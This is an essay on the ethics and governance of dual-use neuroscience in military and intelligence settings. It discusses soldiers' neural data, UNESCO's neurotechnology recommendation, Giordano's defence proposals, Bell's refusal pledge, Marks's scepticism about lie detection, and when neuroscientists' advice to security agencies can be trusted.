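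Mahfoud and colleagues object to the idea of dual use itself. They argue that a division between civilian and military uses no longer works when armed forces operate at home and defence agencies fund basic science. They want regulators to look for specific harmful uses in the political, security, intelligence and military domains. One of their political examples is a 2015 experiment in which Roberta Sellaro and colleagues applied a weak current to volunteers' brains and reported less implicit bias against members of another group. If a government used such a method to change its citizens' attitudes, it would raise serious questions even if the military were not involved.

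This criticism applies more to the European Union's rules than to Giordano, who already counts intelligence and other harmful uses as dual use. The EU required the Human Brain Project, its large brain-research programme, to focus exclusively on civil applications, and a brain scanner for police interrogations could arguably have counted as civil. Giordano's method would still improve if assessors had to consider each of the four domains, because they would be less likely to overlook police forces and ministries. They would have to decide separately which uses to forbid. Mahfoud and colleagues accept that some political uses, such as better anti-smoking campaigns, may raise few concerns.

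The Human Brain Project tried to put the broader view into practice under the name "responsible dual use". Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, describe how the project's ethicists held dialogues with scientists to anticipate possible uses, reflect on them, engage outsiders and act on the results. They did this early in the research because EU definitions built around the export of goods apply too late to influence basic science. In neurorobotics, which connects models of the brain to robots, participants discussed future military uses of mobile machines.

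The dialogues are closer to daily research than an advisory panel is, and they give scientists a reason to raise concerns before they have a product to defend. Their effect is less clear. Aicardi and colleagues conclude that neurorobotics did not necessarily need immediate intervention, and they do not describe a project that the dialogues altered or stopped. Mahfoud and colleagues, who include Aicardi, criticise self-regulation by companies and universities because it has not proven able to end objectionable research. "Responsible dual use" has not yet proven able to do so either.

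### Soldiers' neural data and the rules of 2025 and 2026

DeFranco and colleagues describe two ways to harm people through neurodata. Someone could alter the data so that others treat a person or group differently, or use accurate data to design an intervention aimed at them. For example, a falsified record of poor concentration might end a pilot's career, or an enemy might exploit an accurate record of what distracts the pilot. DeFranco and colleagues therefore want rules on who can access the data and how.

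The US Air Force is already working with such data in a $1.2 million project with Neurable, a start-up that makes headphones with electrodes in them (Sternstein, 2026, *AI-powered military neurotech*). Researchers will compare brainwaves with performance on mental tasks, including memory tests after sleep loss, so that a headset can warn service members when their concentration falls. In the full report, which Marine Corps Times carried, Giordano says that any use of this data requires "ongoing, active informed consent", during service and afterwards, and that people must be able to opt out without penalty. He also says the data should serve only the wellbeing of the person it comes from.

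An Air Force scientist told Sternstein that the laboratory anonymises the recordings. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, replied that anonymity may not last, because better AI could later link a recording to the person recorded. Soldiers therefore have to consent to what people might learn from the data in ten years, which nobody can explain to them today. Deleting recordings once they have served their purpose would protect soldiers more dependably than promising anonymity.

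American law gives soldiers little protection. Sternstein counts four states that protect neural data (California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana), but they do so through consumer privacy laws, which seem unlikely to restrain a commander. Cabrera and colleagues leave open whether the country needs laws specific to neurotechnology, since the Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that mislead customers or handle their data carelessly. That might protect people who buy Neurable's headphones, but probably not soldiers who are issued a headset, because they are not customers.

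In *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*, a Geneva Academy working paper, Andrew (2025) identifies a deeper problem with consent. Many brain signals are involuntary, so people cannot choose what they reveal once they put the device on. It is also unclear whether the law should treat the signals as medical information, biometric data or a new category. Andrew calls for international cooperation so that developers cannot move to the country with the weakest rules. DeFranco and colleagues share this worry about research tourism.

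The main international step so far has been UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. It promotes freedom of thought and advises governments to create legal and ethical frameworks for monitoring the technology. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), which promotes the Recommendation, lists military or security use among the risks of misuse. But the Recommendation is non-binding (Global Issues, *Mind over machine*, 2025), so a government could endorse it and leave its military programmes unchanged.

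Disarmament bodies have done less. Mantellassi and Madziwa find that most UN discussion of neurotechnology has taken place at UNESCO and the Human Rights Council, and that security forums have given it little attention. UNIDIR has since held a conference on neurotechnology, and its *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026) covers existing rules and possible international action. Efforts to close the treaty gap for devices would probably have to begin in disarmament and security forums, because neither privacy law nor UNESCO's guidance bans weapons.

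### What Giordano asked for in 2026

In their August 2026 essay, Giordano and Schmidle make five recommendations to the Department of War. They want a permanent centre for cognitive security and a national intelligence programme to monitor foreign neurotechnology, especially in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also recommend a system for combining behavioural, social and brain-related data, training in resistance to manipulation, and a ten-year research portfolio comparable to past investments in nuclear deterrence.

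None of the five requests that Giordano and Schmidle make to defence planners is devoted to governance. They say the data system must have "appropriate legal and ethical safeguards", and their line of work on governance calls for frameworks to ensure responsible development and use. They do not say who would write these frameworks, what they would forbid or who could enforce them. The requests to planners are much more specific. This imbalance is partly explained by the essay being a short research agenda, but Giordano could still have asked the department to reserve a share of the ten-year portfolio for ethics work, since he had already published a proposal of this kind.

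Oversight matters especially because the programme would reach well beyond soldiers. Giordano and Schmidle want to assess the mental vulnerabilities of military forces, government institutions and "critical populations", and to use AI to track emotional trends that affect national security. They also describe computer models that could predict group behaviour, and a shift from mass persuasion to "precision influence". They do not rule out modelling Americans. If the department did, it would be a political use in Mahfoud and colleagues' sense, and a review of weapons or medical devices would probably not cover it.

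The proposed data system also seems to conflict with what Giordano told Sternstein seven months earlier. The department cannot add a soldier's neural data to a database for planning operations if that data may serve only the soldier's wellbeing. If such use is allowed, the soldier needs to know before putting on the headset and have a way to get the data removed.

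## Whether neuroscientists should take part in security decisions

The programme that Giordano and Schmidle want would need neuroscientists to build it, and its safeguards would need neuroscientists who could explain what it can detect. A scientist approached by a defence or intelligence agency can refuse, advise on limits, or help develop applications. Advice and development overlap. For example, if an agency asks whether brain scans can expose lies, a scientist who answers that the scans fail when people move their heads warns officials not to rely on them, but also tells the engineers what to fix.

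### The case for refusal

In 2010 Curtis Bell, an emeritus scientist at Oregon Health and Science University, asked his colleagues to sign a pledge. Signers promise to learn about uses of neuroscience that violate basic human rights or international law, and to refuse to knowingly help develop them (Darnovsky, *Socially Responsible Science*, 2010). Bell later defended the pledge in a book on neurotechnology and national security that Giordano edited. By then neuroscientists in 17 countries had signed it, and Uruguay's neuroscience society had included its substance in an ethical statement.

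Bell concentrates on torture and aggressive war, meaning a war that is neither in self-defence nor authorised by the United Nations Security Council. His pledge allows signers to study any part of the brain, and even to take military money, unless the armed force paying them is engaged in torture or aggressive war. In that case, they must refuse harmless projects too. In Bell's example, a signer could not help a navy fighting an aggressive war by studying how quickly sailors react in emergencies.

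A signer must therefore judge the government as well as the project. Two American signers who disagreed about the legality of invading Iraq in 2003 would have had opposite duties if the navy had offered them the same study. Bell accepts that signers must decide for themselves, although courts have the final word on what counts as torture or aggressive war. Center for Genetics and Society's *Two Neuroscientists Who Get It Right* reproduces a set of principles that includes a stricter rule, which is to take no military funding at all. This rule avoids the difficulty and is easier to follow, but it would also rule out defence-funded research on treating post-traumatic stress.

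Some scientists would rather leave these decisions to elected governments. Bell replies that democracies violate human rights too. Another neuroscientist found it "kind of creepy" to pledge not to do things he had no intention of doing, and Bell answers that doctors who mean no harm still take the Hippocratic oath. This is a fair defence, but it makes the pledge mainly a way of changing professional culture, and Bell does not name a project that it has stopped. Choccy (2010), in *Neuroscience and war*, doubts that statements achieve much unless scientists withdraw their labour, and thinks American psychologists who withheld dues from their professional association applied more pressure.

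Refusing all work connected with prisons would also rule out work that might protect prisoners. Geneva Academy (2026) considers how neurotechnology in detention and interrogation might strengthen protection against torture as well as create new dangers. Bell's pledge would let a signer work on the protective uses.

### Marks's scepticism

Jonathan Marks, a bioethicist at Pennsylvania State University, worries about how readily officials believe brain science. In a 2010 article he called himself a "neuroskeptic", and he developed the argument in a chapter for the book Giordano edited. Most people need an expert to interpret a brain image, and the image in turn makes the expert more convincing. Marks calls this the "image-expert bootstrap". He compares it with US Secretary of State Colin Powell's 2003 presentation to the Security Council, in which captions on satellite photographs identified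 buildings as Iraqi weapons sites. Investigators later found no evidence of an active programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Marks's most detailed evidence comes from records of 768 polygraph tests that the US Air Force conducted in Iraq between 2004 and 2006, which he and a colleague obtained through freedom-of-information requests. About half the tests indicated no deception and almost as many indicated some. Only 10 per cent of the requests for tests contained enough detail for an examiner to ask about a specific issue. Examiners complained that interrogators used a failed test as "a hammer" against detainees and that interrogators regularly claimed people had failed when they had passed. The presence of trained examiners evidently did not prevent misuse.

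Lowenberg, Simon and colleagues (2010), in *Misuse Made Plain*, object that such examples concern polygraphs, satellite photographs and behavioural psychology rather than neuroscience. They treat scepticism as a method rather than a conclusion, and define misuse as applying unreliable science or applying reliable science to illegitimate ends. How reliable the science must be, they say, depends on the setting. For instance, police may use a polygraph to find leads even where courts would reject the result.

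They are right that we can't judge whether a brain scanner works from a bad polygraph programme, but we can learn something from it about the agencies that would use the scanner. Kyle Thomsen, a philosopher who also contributed to the book, points out that accurate lie detection could make torture more likely. One practical argument against torture is that victims say anything to make it stop. If interrogators could check each answer with a scanner, that argument would be much weaker. A scientist who truthfully reported that the scanner worked would then have helped the torturers, even if the report was neutral.

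Marks proposed a national advisory committee on neurosecurity with scientific, ethical and legal experts, and he wants the public to be able to challenge decisions. He therefore disagrees with Giordano more about who can check experts than about whether they should advise. But public challenge is difficult to arrange because governments often classify security uses, as Lowenberg and colleagues point out.

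### The case for taking part

In a short 2010 paper in the same journal issue, Giordano, Chris Forsythe and James Olds answered Marks by calling for preparedness and "an ethics of responsible action". Giordano cites this paper in his introduction to the edited book to support the strategic argument that treaties do not guarantee cooperation, and that countries that restrain their own research may leave an imbalance of power for others to exploit. If so, refusal by American scientists would not remove the danger. This is a good reason to study what other countries can do, but a poor reason to help with coercive interrogation, which is wrong whether or not a rival practises it.

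Giordano made a more modest case on his blog, which the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies quoted while he worked there. He wanted "some – but certainly not all –" neuroscientists and neuroethicists to join officials' policy discussions, where they would report what neuroscience can and cannot do and help write the directives that govern its use. This leaves room for colleagues who refuse on principle. He leaves open who chooses the scientists, and an agency that picks its own advisers will be tempted to pick people who already like its plans.

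Tennison and Moreno add that cutting ties between public science and national security may only drive the same research into secrecy, where the public can no longer hold anyone accountable. They would rather scientists help set the rules for their dealings with security agencies, and mention the nuclear scientists who opposed atomic weapons and contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s.

The warning is plausible, but they do not give an example of a boycott that had this effect. Participation does not guarantee openness either. In his foreword to the edited book, Moreno recalls the LSD experiments that the CIA and the US Army ran in the 1950s and 1960s, which needed willing scientists and doctors. The nuclear example also fits Bell's position fairly well, since someone can refuse to build a weapon and still help negotiate limits on it.

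### What neuroscientists think

For *Security implications and governance of cognitive neuroscience*, Kosal and Huang (2015) asked researchers at American universities about the security implications of their work. They emailed 1,990 people between July and December 2009. Of these, 209 gave substantive replies and 178 completed the questionnaire, which covered dual use, ethics, laboratory management, publication, regulation and funding.

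Respondents saw more danger in other people's research than in their own. Forty-eight per cent could imagine a state programme or terrorists misusing a colleague's work, but only 13 per cent could imagine this happening to their own. About a quarter saw no security risk in anyone's research. Eighty-nine per cent of respondents had not considered the security implications when they submitted papers for publication.

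Their support for oversight depended on how much control it took away from them.

| Proposal | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| National code of conduct | About 44 | About 25 |
| International code of conduct | About 44 | 29 |
| National research advisory board | 25 | 28 |
| Ethics board to monitor publications | 9 | 60 |

Many of the others were undecided. More than three-quarters rejected a duty to withhold findings that people could misuse. Seventy-seven per cent would take defence money for defensive research, such as better treatment for post-traumatic stress, while 53 per cent would refuse it for offensive purposes.

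These figures support part of Giordano's case. Many scientists had given the matter little thought, so an agency could not assume that any good neuroscientist would make a good adviser on dual use. But only about 11 per cent of those invited replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The answers are also 17 years old and predate the BRAIN Initiative. Sattler and colleagues' more recent survey was of military officers, so it does not update these answers.

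Kosal and Huang go too far when they write that their findings show "scientific engagement is an effective mechanism" for settling the role of neuroscientists. They measured opinions and did not follow any adviser or policy. Researchers could test whether engagement works by comparing military proposals that independent scientists reviewed with similar proposals that they did not review, and counting how many in each group officials changed or dropped. Kosal and Huang also suggest that governments could win scientists over by framing military investment in strictly defensive terms. Scientists should be wary of this, because the "defensive" label is as hard to enforce in neuroscience as in biodefence research.

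The survey is more useful as an argument for education. Respondents who had heard more about research ethics at conferences were more likely to support codes of conduct, although people who already favoured rules may have chosen to attend those sessions. Fewer than 15 per cent had attended a conference with a strong focus on ethics in the previous year. Bell calls education a necessary first step but fears that universities will bury the issue in courses and conferences. Training would probably do more good if scientists practised making actual decisions, such as what to ask a defence funder about a device's intended users before accepting a grant.

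### Whether advisers lend legitimacy

An expert's name can make a bad programme look respectable. After the September 2001 attacks, the psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen designed a brutal interrogation regime for American detainees. Marks, drawing on a New York Times account, reports that neither had conducted a real interrogation or done relevant research. They had psychology credentials and were familiar with a training course that exposed American troops to the kinds of abuse they might suffer as prisoners. The director of Physicians for Human Rights said in 2017 that health professionals had provided "legal cover for torture" in this period.

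Giordano could fairly reply that better scientists would have spotted the plan's basic mistake, which was trying to get accurate information with methods that are good at producing false confessions. Yet Marks notes that some psychologists tried to warn the administration, which went ahead anyway. The episode shows why officials need competent advice, but also that they can ignore it and choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear.

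The objection is harder to answer when an adviser also proposes applications. In *Development and Employment of Neurocognitive Science in Intelligence Operations*, Giordano, Casebeer and colleagues recommend "NEURINT" (neurocognitive intelligence) for dealing with radical groups such as ISIS. Analysts would study online narratives and people's observed behaviour for clues to how members of a group think. Intelligence and military staff could then write the messages most likely to affect those people, or manipulate their psychological states to gain an advantage, including in operations that use force.

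Giordano and colleagues set ethical conditions for using NEURINT: users should aim to prevent war, choose the least harmful technique against a realistic threat, and meet the strictest current international legal standards. They admit that specific NEURINT methods "are yet to be fully developed". Still, they go well beyond reporting what the science can and cannot do. Bell's pledge opposes "manipulation" that violates human rights and personhood, so a signer might help write messages that discourage recruitment but would have to refuse to help interrogators break a prisoner's resistance.

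The white paper also suggests that NEURINT could make "human terrain teams" more effective. The US military used these teams to send social scientists into war zones to study local people. According to Transcend's *Neuroscience and National Security*, the American Anthropological Association had denounced the programme, partly because people may be unable to give informed consent to a scientist in uniform. Giordano and colleagues do not mention this objection, though an ethical adviser ought to raise problems of this sort.

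Giordano has been open about many of his ties. In the edited book, he thanks the Office of Naval Research and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin for funding, and lists his seat on DARPA's NELSI panel. *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, which he wrote with Tennison and Moreno, discloses that he received support from the Office of Naval Research and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The intelligence white paper gives its contributors' affiliations, including Casebeer's post at Lockheed Martin, but has no funding statement. Giordano's ties do not prove that money shaped his advice, but they give him an interest in the view that scientists should work with defence agencies. Moreno has a similar interest, since he advises national security agencies, according to the Center for American Progress.

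Giordano defends involvement on the grounds that it produces expertise. He says almost 30 years of work in the field have shown him how armed forces use brain science in medicine and operations, and someone without that experience could easily misjudge what a commander needs or a device can do. But outsiders can contribute too. Marks used public-records law to learn about the polygraph tests in Iraq. *Nine Areas of Neuroethical Importance* (Frankel, Cabrera and colleagues, 2017) is open written advice from an International Neuroethics Society task force to the National Academies survey on national security, which also received the white papers by Giordano and his colleagues. Access is valuable for judging secret projects, but much useful advice does not require it.

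### Conditions for trusting the advice

One of Giordano's own conditions is that advisers report the limits of the science as well as its promise. In the edited book, he also sets conditions for security agencies close to those in the intelligence white paper, and adds that agencies must find other corroborating evidence before they act. An outsider could check a programme against these criteria if the agency published enough about it. Giordano wants public discussion, but only with "relative transparency", to avoid exposing sensitive details. Tennison and colleagues also call it vital to inform the public, while recognising that security agencies rely on secrecy and science on openness.

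Giordano does not set out the remaining conditions, but the history of interrogation gives good reasons for them. Each time they give advice, advisers should disclose their funding, their posts and any stake they have in the technology. Giordano often makes such disclosures himself but does not require them of others. Advisers should also be free to publish their conclusions and dissents, and the agency should be able to remove only specific secrets. Otherwise an agency could advertise that it had consulted a famous neuroscientist while hiding that person's advice to stop.

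Scientists who advise security agencies also need the power to refuse. A scientist cannot easily leave a project if the laboratory would lose its grant, so the agency seeking advice should not control that scientist's research money. Advisers who resign should be able to explain why in public. The agency should also publish a reply to each recommendation, or at least the number it rejected if the details are secret, so that outsiders can see whether it has ever changed a plan because a scientist objected.
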